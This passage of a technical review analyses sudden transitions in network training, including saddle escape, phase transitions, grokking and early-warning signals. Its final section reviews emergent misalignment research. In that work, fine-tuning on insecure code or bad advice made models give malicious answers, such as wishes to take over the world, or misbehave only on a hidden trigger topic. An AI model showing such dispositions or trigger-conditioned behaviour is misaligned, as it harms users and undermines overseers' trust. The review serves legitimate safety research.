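With η = 0.8 and λ₀ = 0.000001, the strength is still below 1% of its final value at time 5.6. It then climbs from 10% to 90% between times 7.1 and 9.9. The loss stays on a plateau and then drops, much as it would if the network had crossed a threshold.

But the unlearned state was unstable from the start. It is a saddle, so disturbances shrink in some directions and grow in others. Here, differences between a and b shrink, while a common value w grows at rate η. The system leaves this equilibrium slowly at first and then quickly, without a bifurcation, in a process called saddle escape. There is no stable state whose recovery could slow down. An analyst could still get a false signal, because the variance within a moving window grows roughly as exp(4ηt) early on unless the analyst first removes the trend.

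The delay is longer for weaker features. The network takes 16.1 time units to learn half of the feature at η = 0.4, compared with 8.5 at η = 0.8. Data with several features can therefore produce a series of plateaus and drops, with the strongest feature learned first. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

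A third layer lengthens the plateau much more than the climb. Near zero, w′ ≈ ηw², so smaller weights grow more slowly. From the same starting strength, with w = 0.01, a three-layer network needs about 124 time units to learn half the feature, but the climb from 10% to 90% again takes only about 2.7.

Weight decay can make this long delay permanent. If w starts at 0.01, the pull from the data is 0.8 × 0.01² and the pull from weight decay is β × 0.01, so any β above 0.008 drives the weights back to zero. Two training runs with nearly the same weight decay can therefore have opposite outcomes, even if no settings change during training.

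### First-order and second-order transitions

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, classify the effect of weight decay by a different rule, taken from physics. They consider how the lowest achievable loss changes with weight decay. A transition is first-order if the first derivative of this minimum loss jumps, and second-order if the first derivative is continuous but the second jumps. They proved that a linear network has no transition without a hidden layer, a second-order transition with one hidden layer (L = 2), and a first-order transition with more than one.

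For L = 1, the equation w′ = η − w − βw has one equilibrium, with recovery rate 1 + β, and no bifurcation. For L = 2, the minimum loss is ½(η − β)² below the loss of the unlearned state when β is less than η, and equal to it when β is greater. At β = η, the first derivative of the minimum loss with respect to β is continuous but the second jumps from −1 to 0, so the second-order transition coincides with the pitchfork.

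The match is looser for L = 3. Up to a constant, the loss is

½λ² − ηλ + (3β/2)λ^(2/3).

The learned and unlearned states have equal loss at β = (η/2)^(4/3), which is 0.295 for η = 0.8. There the lowest-loss state switches from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0, and the slope of the minimum loss with respect to β drops from 0.81 to 0. However, no eigenvalue reaches zero, and the recovery rates are 0.59 for the learned state and 0.295 for the unlearned one. Each rate depends on the curvature of the loss at that state's minimum, not on the difference in loss between the two states.

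Whether a first-order transition gives warning therefore depends on when the system switches. If strong noise or a long wait keeps the system in the deeper valley, it switches near the point where the two valleys have equal loss, without slowing down first. If it stays in the learned valley until that valley disappears, it switches at the fold and slows down beforehand.

| Layers | Transition | Bifurcation when the feature is lost | Slowing as β falls, feature unlearned | Slowing as β rises, feature learned |
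|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | No | No |
| 2 | Second-order, β = η | Supercritical pitchfork, β = η | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | First-order, at equal loss | Fold, at a higher β | None at the transition | Yes, if the state lasts until the fold |

The gap between the equal-loss point and the fold widens with depth. For η = 0.8, the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues put equal loss at 0.195 and the fold at 0.275 with four layers. With ten layers, the values are 0.068 and 0.194. In very deep networks, the fold approaches η²/4 while the equal-loss point approaches zero, so a network can keep a learned feature well past the point where the unlearned state has lower loss.

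Ziyin and Ueda also trained networks from the unlearned state with added noise. With one hidden layer, the loss fell from the start. With more hidden layers, it first rose slowly and then dropped, as expected if noise has to lift the weights over a barrier. Ziyin and Ueda suggest removing the barrier by penalising a higher power of the weights. For L layers, a penalty proportional to the weights' size raised to the power L + 1 pulls on small weights more weakly than the data do, so the unlearned state is no longer stable.

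### Can noise release a trapped network?

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately trapped three-layer linear networks in states that lacked one or both of the two features they had to learn. The networks had 170 weights, and the features had strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. Ersoy and Wiesner raised the weight decay past one or both folds, which removed one or both features, then lowered it to 0.32 and kept training with 50 different random seeds. Networks with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Networks that lacked only the weaker feature took about 5,500 epochs to learn it. Those that lacked both took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and more than 10,000 in total to learn both.

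Ersoy and Wiesner propose that batch noise eventually pushes a trapped network over the barrier, and that this could explain grokking, a late and abrupt improvement on unseen data. If so, the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each training step). They tested five learning rates, and a straight line fit the results with R² = 0.991. Its slope implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

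That barrier is hard to reconcile with the model. At β = 0.32 and η = 0.8, Ersoy and Wiesner put the unstable state at λ ≈ 0.41 and the barrier at about 0.003. But their equilibrium condition, λ − η + βλ^(−1/3) = 0, gives an unstable state at 0.09 and a stable one at 0.34. The loss formula in their main text also lacks a factor of L in the weight-decay term, so its derivative does not match that condition. With the factor restored, the barrier is 0.028, still only about a fifth of the measured value. They attribute the excess to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But their correction is proportional to the noise temperature, so it shifts the logarithm of every escape time by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. An error in converting learning rates into temperatures would be a more natural explanation.

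The direction of the escape is also puzzling. At a weight decay of 0.32, above the equal-loss point of 0.295, the state with the weaker feature learned is not the global minimum, contrary to Ersoy and Wiesner. The barrier to learning the feature is 0.028 and the barrier to losing it is only 0.009, so constant noise should cause the feature to be lost more readily than learned. One caption gives the weight decay as 0.03, which would make learning favourable but shrink the barrier to about 0.00002.

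Wang and Jacot (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. They studied networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix and proved that, for small enough weight decay and learning rate, batch noise can remove a learned feature but never restore one. They conclude that it is inadequate to treat batch noise as ordinary thermal noise, which the escape-time formula does. The three-layer equation shows why, because batch noise in w is proportional to w² and so disappears in the unlearned state. In one run, a three-layer network dropped to a single feature at around step 2,000, and only copies taken after the drop later filled in the missing entry correctly.

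The theorem may not cover learning rates as large as 0.08, which Ersoy and Wiesner used for the trapping runs, so it does not rule out their result. Large steps or small leftover weights could have allowed the networks to escape.

Leftover weights are a particularly plausible explanation for another of their experiments, in which a network was trained on only 25 examples with a weight decay of 0.0025. Its error on unseen data stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. The stated batch size was 64, larger than the whole training set, so there was no batch noise unless the batches repeated examples at random. A leftover weight of roughly 0.01 in the weaker feature would be just outside the trap. The three-layer equation then gives a delay of about the observed length without noise, which would make the plateau a saddle escape.

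The trapping runs show that the same network, data and weight decay can give delays of 10 or 10,000 epochs depending on where training starts. They do not show whether noise-driven barrier crossing causes the long delays.

### Networks with curved responses

Ladewig and colleagues tested how far the linear results extend by training 20 three-layer networks with curved (tanh) responses on data for which a linear network is already optimal. The features appeared in jumps, at weight decays close to those predicted for linear networks. This is the easiest case, because a network with curved responses can't improve on a linear one here.

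Classifying images of handwritten digits is a harder test. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) identifies five transitions in a digit classifier as the weight decay varies, and matches them to the learning and unlearning of features. Ladewig and colleagues analysed the weights from these experiments and found that the effective number of features in each layer jumped at the transitions and was similar across layers. Below a weight decay of about 0.02, this number diverged between layers and the sudden onsets disappeared. They interpret this as the range in which the curved responses matter and a linear description fails.

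## Sudden gains in capability during training

Most networks are too complicated to solve, so researchers have to infer from training runs whether a sudden gain involves a bifurcation. The debate centers on two cases from 2022, grokking and the formation of induction heads, which are small circuits that let a language model continue a repeated pattern.

### Two observations from 2022

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI discovered grokking in a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. They trained it on sums such as 50 + 60 = 13, in which one subtracts 97 from any total of 97 or more. There are 9,409 such sums, and the network saw a random half of them. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026). The network soon fitted its training examples, but its accuracy on the other half did not rise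 until much later.

An induction head is a type of attention head, the transformer component that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. If a text mentions Kavita Rao and "Kavita" later appears again, the induction head draws on the position just after the first "Kavita" and raises the probability that "Rao" comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the word before it.

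Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly during training. According to Aoyama (2026), they consider these heads the main cause of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Aoyama adds that some researchers call the abrupt formation a phase transition.

The two-part design suggests a simpler explanation. Each head is little use for this purpose without the other. If their strengths are a and b, the benefit is roughly proportional to ab, so each strength grows at a rate proportional to the other, as in the two-layer linear network. Both strengths could then stay near zero for a long time and grow quickly once training escapes the saddle, with no bifurcation. This is only an analogy, because a real transformer trains many other components at the same time.

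### A pitchfork in an attached probe

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) derives a supercritical pitchfork, which is a continuous transition, and uses it to explain grokking. The pitchfork occurs in a probe attached to the network, so it does not by itself show that the network changes continuously. The probe sorts the network's internal activity into clusters, using K movable centres and a precision β, which is higher when the assumed clusters are narrower. It learns alongside the network without influencing it.

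Two centres on a line are enough to show how the pitchfork arises. Suppose the activity has mean zero and variance s², and the centres are at ε and −ε. Each centre moves towards the average of all points, weighted by the probability that they belong to it. For small ε, this average is at βs²ε for the centre at ε and at −βs²ε for the other. The centres therefore merge if βs² is less than 1 and separate if it is greater, so the critical precision is β_c = 1/s². In many dimensions, s² is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. In Yang's calculation, the merged state recovers at a rate of (β/K)(1 − β/β_c), which falls to zero at β_c.

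Yang trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1. The precision passed its critical value at about step 37. The network had fitted its training examples by about step 253 and generalised at about step 8,900. Any slowing before the pitchfork therefore occurs in the probe within the first 37 steps, before the network has memorised its examples.

The crossing came equally early in three runs without weight decay, none of which generalised within 50,000 steps, so it cannot distinguish runs that will grok from those that will not. Yang proposes to forecast grokking from the ratio β/β_c together with the weight decay, but in practice nearly all the predictive power comes from the weight decay.

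Yang interprets the long plateau as a slow departure from a state that has already lost stability. The pitchfork equation does not explain why the departure is so slow. By step 100, the logarithm of β/β_c is 3, so β is at least 20 times its critical value. By the formula above, the centres should then separate at least 19 times as fast as β/K, the rate at which the probe's stable motions settle. The delay must come from the network's own training, which the equation leaves out.

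Yang's most useful evidence is a comparison of different weight decays, with three runs at each:

| Weight decay | Steps to generalise | Yang's fitted curve | Steps × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 | 14,717 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 | 17,607 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 | 11,445 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 | 11,217 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 | 11,643 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 | 8,900 |

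In the fitted curve, the delay is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. Yang reports an error of about 10% throughout, but the curve is 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2 and 16% too low at 0.7. The product in the last column stays within a factor of two while the weight decay changes tenfold. A slow drift whose pace depends on weight decay would produce this pattern, and there is no sign of a threshold in the range. The runs without weight decay do not prove that grokking requires it, because they ended at 50,000 steps, when the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 had not generalised either.

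### Two competing minima

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is a discontinuous transition. They analysed networks with two trainable layers using a mean-field approximation, which replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the analysis gives two competing minima, one for memorisation and one for generalisation. When the generalisation minimum becomes favoured, the network's internal representation changes discontinuously. Simulations also showed hysteresis, which a smooth change would not produce.

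Rubin and colleagues compare the network after grokking to a mixed phase, such as ice and water together. The network then has useful representations of the rule behind the data, which differ sharply from its earlier ones.

If Rubin and colleagues are right, recovery need not slow before the switch, as in the three-layer linear network. The number of layers alone does not determine the order of the transition, because Ziyin and Ueda found a second-order transition in linear networks with one hidden layer, the same depth as the networks Rubin and colleagues studied.

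Theories of this kind compare the states that a network settles into under different settings. In a grokking run, the settings stay fixed, so something else has to move the network from one minimum to the other. Ersoy and Wiesner propose batch noise. But Yang's networks grokked even though they trained on all the examples at every step, which produces no batch noise. Batch noise therefore cannot be necessary for grokking.

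Transitions are well established in simpler models. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) solved two rule-learning models exactly in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, obtaining critical exponents and the distribution of grokking times.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes applying a test that physicists use on materials to networks that can't be solved exactly. Even a true discontinuity looks slightly smooth in a finite system, but a real transition becomes sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover does not. The method is to vary the size of the problem and rule out a smooth crossover before examining whether the transition is first-order (discontinuous) or second-order (continuous). A long delay followed by a sharp change is compatible with either.

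### Delays without a transition

Zhang and colleagues deny that grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* describes their alternative as computational glass relaxation. A glass forms when a liquid cools so quickly that its molecules become stuck in a disordered arrangement, though they keep shifting towards a more stable one, sometimes for a very long time. By analogy, fast memorisation leaves the weights in a poor arrangement, and generalisation comes from their slow rearrangement.

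This account also implies that early-warning signals could mislead. A physical glass relaxes more slowly as it ages. If networks do the same, autocorrelation could rise throughout the plateau even with no bifurcation ahead.

Tian and colleagues offer another explanation that does not involve a transition. They consider two regions of weight space, one where loss is low on the training examples and one where it is low on the held-out examples. If the regions overlap only partly, a network can enter the first region early and move through it for a long time before reaching the overlap. The data and the architecture determine both regions, so the loss landscape does not need to change during training.

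To test the idea, Tian and colleagues changed only the choice of training sums. Most sums have a mirror image, since x + y = y + x, and a random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the held-out set. They instead put both versions in the same set, keeping the number of training sums unchanged. Accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low in all ten repetitions.

The symmetric split gives the network less information than a random split, because the training half includes only 50% of the mirror pairs, compared with at least one version of 75% of them in a random half. A network that has learned only that order does not matter can also answer about half of the held-out sums from memory after a random split, but that knowledge does not help after the symmetric split.

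Several common indicators of grokking failed here. The training loss still showed slingshots, sudden spikes that often accompany grokking. The network's Fourier components, which measure how far it has learned to represent numbers as waves, indicated slight progress when there was none. The size of the training set was also uninformative, since it had not changed.

The missing information is probably only part of the explanation. Yang's networks grokked on a random 30% of the sums, which covers only 51% of the mirror pairs. Differences in architecture, weight decay or training length may explain why they succeeded. Tian and colleagues also claim that the two regions align as the data set grows. They tested this indirectly by varying the learning rate and weight decay at seven data sizes. Pure memorisation became rarer and then disappeared, but grokking did not occur at any size, so they could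 not watch it disappear.

A network's *weight norm* is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, a measure of their overall size. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that, for a given task and weight decay, networks generalised when this norm had shrunk to the same value, to within 1–2%. The networks still generalised when the researchers held the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of this value throughout training, even though the value looks like a critical point. The time they took was proportional to exp(7.5ρ).

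By this formula, a norm 15% above the usual value makes the delay about 9.5 times as long as a norm 15% below it. If the norm were the control parameter of a bifurcation, the delay should grow without limit near a particular value, as it does just past a fold, but the formula is exponential and has no such value. The formula overestimates the delay when the norm exceeds about 1.25 times its usual value, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, changes the effect.

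### Gradual learning with a sudden score

Some jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023 about emergent abilities, which language models appear to gain abruptly as developers make them larger. In Truong and colleagues' summary, the abruptness is partly an artefact of discontinuous metrics.

A network's score can rise suddenly even when the network improves steadily. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, or pieces of text, and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent and the accuracy per token is p, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.006 to 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35. No state loses stability, so there is no critical slowing down to detect. The accuracy per token would give better warning than any statistic of the fluctuations.

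This argument cannot explain grokking on modular sums, where the answer is a single token. Yang also tracked a continuous measure of how tightly the network's activity clusters by correct answer. This measure stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps, then improved more than 10,000-fold within a few hundred.

Still, progress can begin before it becomes visible. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a transformer adds numbers modulo a prime and found measures that improve smoothly before the jump in accuracy. Similarly, in saddle escape, a feature grows throughout the plateau while the loss hardly changes. A signal that rises before grokking may therefore reflect hidden progress rather than slower recovery.

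### Shared fluctuations in the loss

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) bases a warning signal on critical slowing down. An analyst chooses a fixed set of probe examples and records the loss on each one over a sliding window of training steps. The covariance between the losses on two examples measures how much they rise and fall together. Each eigenvalue of the matrix of these covariances gives the strength of one pattern of joint fluctuation. The signal, called spectral heat capacity, is the variance of the eigenvalues. A second statistic, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are involved.

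For 100 probe examples whose losses each have a variance of 1, the two statistics behave as follows:

| Correlation between every pair | Largest eigenvalue | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 25 | 3.9 |

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal gives early warning of second-order transitions, but their proof does not extend to first-order ones. Near a second-order transition, the weights fluctuate more widely in the direction in which they recover slowly, and all losses that depend on this direction fluctuate together. If the losses change in proportion to the weights, the largest eigenvalue grows as 1/k, where k is the recovery rate, and the signal grows roughly as 1/k².

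Even a second-order transition can occur without the warning signal if no noise reaches the weights involved, as with an unlearned feature in the two-layer linear network.

The tests covered four cases already known for sudden changes: deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment (a change of behaviour during fine-tuning). Success on them does not show how often the signal would rise during ordinary learning.

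Ordinary learning seriously confounds the signal because it also makes losses move together. Suppose the losses on N probe examples all fall steadily by c per step, with no fluctuations. Over a window of W steps, every covariance is about c²W²/12, and the spectral heat capacity is about Nc⁴W⁴/144. If learning becomes twice as fast, the signal rises 16-fold, even though no transition is near. As with variance during saddle escape, an analyst would have to remove the trend from each loss before computing the covariances.

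### When the order of training steps matters

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a different signal, the commutator defect, which is based on the curvature of the loss. To compute it at a given moment in training, Xu takes one training step on a random batch of examples, A, and then one on a second random batch, B. Xu then returns to the starting point and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the lengths of the two initial steps, one on each batch.

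For small steps of size η, this distance is about η²|H_B g_A − H_A g_B|, where g and H are the gradient and curvature matrix for each batch. The defect is therefore roughly a curvature divided by a gradient's size.

Xu tested the signal on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it reports how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. Xu dates the rise of the signal to the first moment when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level. These are some of the individual runs:

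| Task | Learning rate | Signal rises at step | Network generalises at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| SCAN | 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 |
| SCAN | 0.001 | not detected | 2,500 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Brackets | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The signal came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and Xu did not detect it in the twelfth. The signal is of little use for predicting when generalisation will come. Of the two bracket runs with the same learning rate, the one with the earlier signal generalised later.

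Xu reports that the lead time on SCAN grows as the grokking time raised to the power 1.18, and treats an exponent above 1 as a general property of grokking. Much of this follows from defining the lead time as the grokking time minus the time of the signal. If the signal always appeared at step 1,000, grokking times between 1,700 and 115,000 would give an exponent of about 1.2. The formula takes the grokking time as an input, so it cannot forecast when grokking will occur.

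The defect doesn't measure slower recovery either. Recovery slows only when a curvature approaches zero, but the defect increases with curvature. It also increases when gradients shrink, as they do once a network fits its training examples. If the gradients drop tenfold at constant curvature, the defect rises tenfold, enough to meet the relative condition, one of the two in Xu's criterion. Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic found that the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that did not grok. This growth may partly mark the end of memorisation.

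Xu also intervened in training. With added noise that increases the defect, models generalised on SCAN at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in unaltered runs. A single large push roughly halved the time to generalisation on the bracket task, but prevented generalisation on SCAN within the available steps. Neither intervention affected modular arithmetic. Restricting the weights to the directions in which they had mainly moved in an earlier run, or penalising other movement, delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. These results show that movement in the other directions matters for generalisation, but not that a stable state was about to disappear.

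*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures hidden progress with a statistic that is 1 if a network's activity varies equally in all available directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In each of ten runs on modular arithmetic, the statistic fell below 0.609 before accuracy on unseen data reached 99%, by 1,020 steps on average. With 128 directions, 0.609 would correspond to equal variation in about 19 of them. Keeping the statistic high by mixing the representations delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. But the statistic also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so the fall may be necessary for grokking in this setting but is not sufficient.

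A more direct test of slowing would be to displace the weights slightly at successively later points on the plateau and time each return, to see whether recovery slows before the network generalises. Truong and colleagues did part of this in their weight-norm experiments. They rescaled the weights once, after memorisation, and the norm returned to its usual course, while the grokking time changed by no more than about 15%.

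### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models are few and small. Xu's largest network has about 1.5 million parameters. Yang used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and is still tiny by current standards. In the layer that Yang examined, activity varies about 380 times as much in one direction as in an average direction. The clustering probe therefore starts beyond its critical precision, and there is no crossing to observe.

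Yang got around this by freezing the language model and training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few features. Before the bifurcation, at about step 261 of 20,000, a feature's preference for one part of speech barely predicted its final preference. The tenth of features with the strongest preferences at step 1,000 later reached an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the weakest tenth. Purity is the share of a feature's strongest responses that belong to a single part of speech. This forecast is useful, but it is available only after the bifurcation, and the frozen language model gained no new ability.

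*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for transitions directly in language models, using diagnostics based on the Poisson distribution, and interprets them using the theory of Rubin and colleagues. Hysteresis would be stronger evidence of two competing minima than a sudden change in such a diagnostic, which would not be enough to establish them.

Large models also learn many things at once. In their work on spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that found asynchronous grokking-like changes during language model pretraining. If abilities appear at different times, the average loss can look smooth while individual abilities change quickly.

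Hennick and Corlouer's signal depends heavily on the choice of probe examples. If only 5 of 100 examples depend on the ability about to appear, and their losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the spectral heat capacity is 0.05, compared with 25 if all 100 depended on it. With a window of 100 independent measurements, chance correlations alone produce a value of about 1, which would hide the change. A developer would need to choose examples that test the ability, which requires some idea of what the model is about to learn.

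## Sudden changes of disposition during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller data set, can change a language model's disposition as well as its abilities. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey.

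The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-cited rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On Betley and colleagues' 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%. The cause is contested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a malicious persona already latent in the model, the intent implied by the training data, and properties of the training process.

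Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls a spike in the loss a bifurcation only if a parameter demonstrably crosses a stability threshold. By that standard, a sudden change during fine-tuning is not enough to establish a bifurcation. The natural control parameter is the share of bad examples in the data, which in a normal run jumps to its final value before the first step and stays there. Training steps only measure time, so a plot of misalignment against steps shows how a model moves after an abrupt change of conditions, not how its stable states depend on those conditions.

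### A direction learned in a narrow window

Edward Turner and colleagues ran the experiment at a much smaller scale in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. The smallest intervention was a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two trainable vectors. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found that the model learned the direction for misalignment in a narrow window of training steps, and that the transition was visible in both the adapter's weights and the model's behaviour.

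*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect such a window. At each step, the method draws two arrows from the adapter's current position, one to its position five steps earlier and one to its position five steps later, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1.

Escape from a saddle point also produces a sharp turn, without any bifurcation. In the simplest saddle, x′ = −x and y′ = y, a path comes in along the x-axis and leaves along the y-axis. The turn can be measured by the cosine of the angle at the corner between the lines to an earlier and a later position, which is −1 for a straight path and 0 for a right-angle turn. For the path with its corner at x = y = 1, the cosine is −0.65 when both positions are one time unit from the corner and −0.10 when they are three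 units away.

A rank-1 adapter has a saddle of this kind because each of its two vectors learns at a rate proportional to the other, as in the two-layer linear network. Training usually starts with one vector at zero and the other random. In 5,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1.4% of its length along any given direction, so the useful component starts small, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Most of the learning should therefore happen in a narrow window, even if the training signal from the data is constant.

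Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using risky financial advice. They saw a spike in the cosine near step 200 that did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and they saw no spike in later phases of training. However, they measured the spike in a rank-1 adapter and compared it with misalignment scores from a larger, rank-32 adapter, so this is weak evidence against the finding of Turner and colleagues.

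### The gradient peaks before the behaviour changes

Arnold and Lörch (2025) tracked the change with several order parameters described in plain English. An order parameter is a number that measures how far a system has moved from one state to another. They found that behaviour shifted well after the peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. Truong describes this peak as an early-warning signal.

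A peak in the gradient norm is a different kind of warning from critical slowing down. In gradient flow, the gradient norm is the speed at which the weights move, so when it peaks, the weights are already changing at their fastest. In the two-layer network without weight decay, the speed w(η − w²) is highest when the feature has reached a third of its final strength. For η = 0.8, behaviour that becomes visible only at 90% of the final strength appears 1.8 time units after the peak, although no bifurcation occurs. Fast learning also raises Hennick and Corlouer's covariance signal, which they tested on emergent misalignment too.

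The peak also would not tell a developer what was changing, only that the model was changing quickly, so it could not show that the model was becoming malicious. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch's estimate that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the gradient norm spiked whenever they switched the data, including from bad advice to good.

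Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tracked when misalignment appeared. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. Until step 8 of one DeepSeek run, alignment stayed close to that of a control model trained on secure code, then it fell sharply. The model had already learned 93% of the task by step 8. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

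"Safe" here means not statistically significantly different from the control. A difference that grows steadily from the first step also takes time to become significant, so a late onset does not prove that nothing changed earlier. The advice to stop training early applies whether the change is gradual or sudden. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance.

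### Steady growth seen through a threshold

Studies of emergent misalignment usually count answers that fall below a cut-off. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, then as the mean falls in equal steps from 90 to 75, 60, 45 and 30, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.003% to 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50%. A steady decline in mean alignment would therefore look like a long period with few misaligned answers, followed by a sharp rise.

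In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared misalignment with the training loss in several models and data sets. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell. This suggests that misalignment develops gradually, although comparing final losses could miss a brief jump within a run.

Experiments that vary the share of bad data are more informative because that share is the control parameter. Wang and colleagues varied it in a data set of fixed size, 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. A "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity they could adjust to increase or reduce misalignment, was already more active at 5%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found a marked decline in GPT-4o's safety at 10% incorrect data.

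The apparent threshold also depends on the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on recipes in which only the fish dishes, and all of them, contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model appeared aligned on standard questions but misbehaved when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Below a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, the disposition would have to be absent, and a misalignment score of zero on a standard test does not show that it is. A pitchfork is unlikely anyway, because helpful and malicious behaviour are not symmetric.

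A transcritical bifurcation is more plausible, but its threshold may be at zero bad data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how fast alignment changes during training. If p is the probability of a misaligned answer, every change in p is multiplied by p(1 − p), so a model that almost never gives such answers changes slowly at first. Suppose that each question learns only from its own examples, and that the good and bad answers in the data resemble the model's own. With a share s of bad answers, their formula then reduces to

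p′ = c·p(1 − p)(s − p),

where c is a positive constant. Near p = 0 this is the transcritical normal form with μ = cs. Any amount of bad data makes p = 0 unstable, and p settles at s. With s = 0.5, p takes about 9.3/c time units to climb from 0.01% to 1%, and a further 8.6/c to reach 25%.

In this simple case, the transcritical bifurcation and saddle escape are two parts of the same process. The system crosses the bifurcation when the trainer adds the first bad examples, and everything afterwards is saddle escape, with no slowing to observe. But the equation covers only questions in the training data, and emergent misalignment concerns all other questions. In Huang and colleagues' full formula, the model's remaining error on the training examples pushes its answers to unrelated questions. When that error is gone, the push stops, and nothing pulls those answers towards any particular value.

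### Is there a second stable state?

A fold would require an aligned state and a misaligned state that are both stable under the same training conditions. Soligo and colleagues found two solutions, but both are misaligned. In the general solution, the model behaves badly everywhere, while in the narrow one it gives bad answers only in the domain of the training data. The general solution has lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) summarises the result as showing that models learn the narrow solution only with an added KL penalty, which discourages them from departing from the original model's answers.

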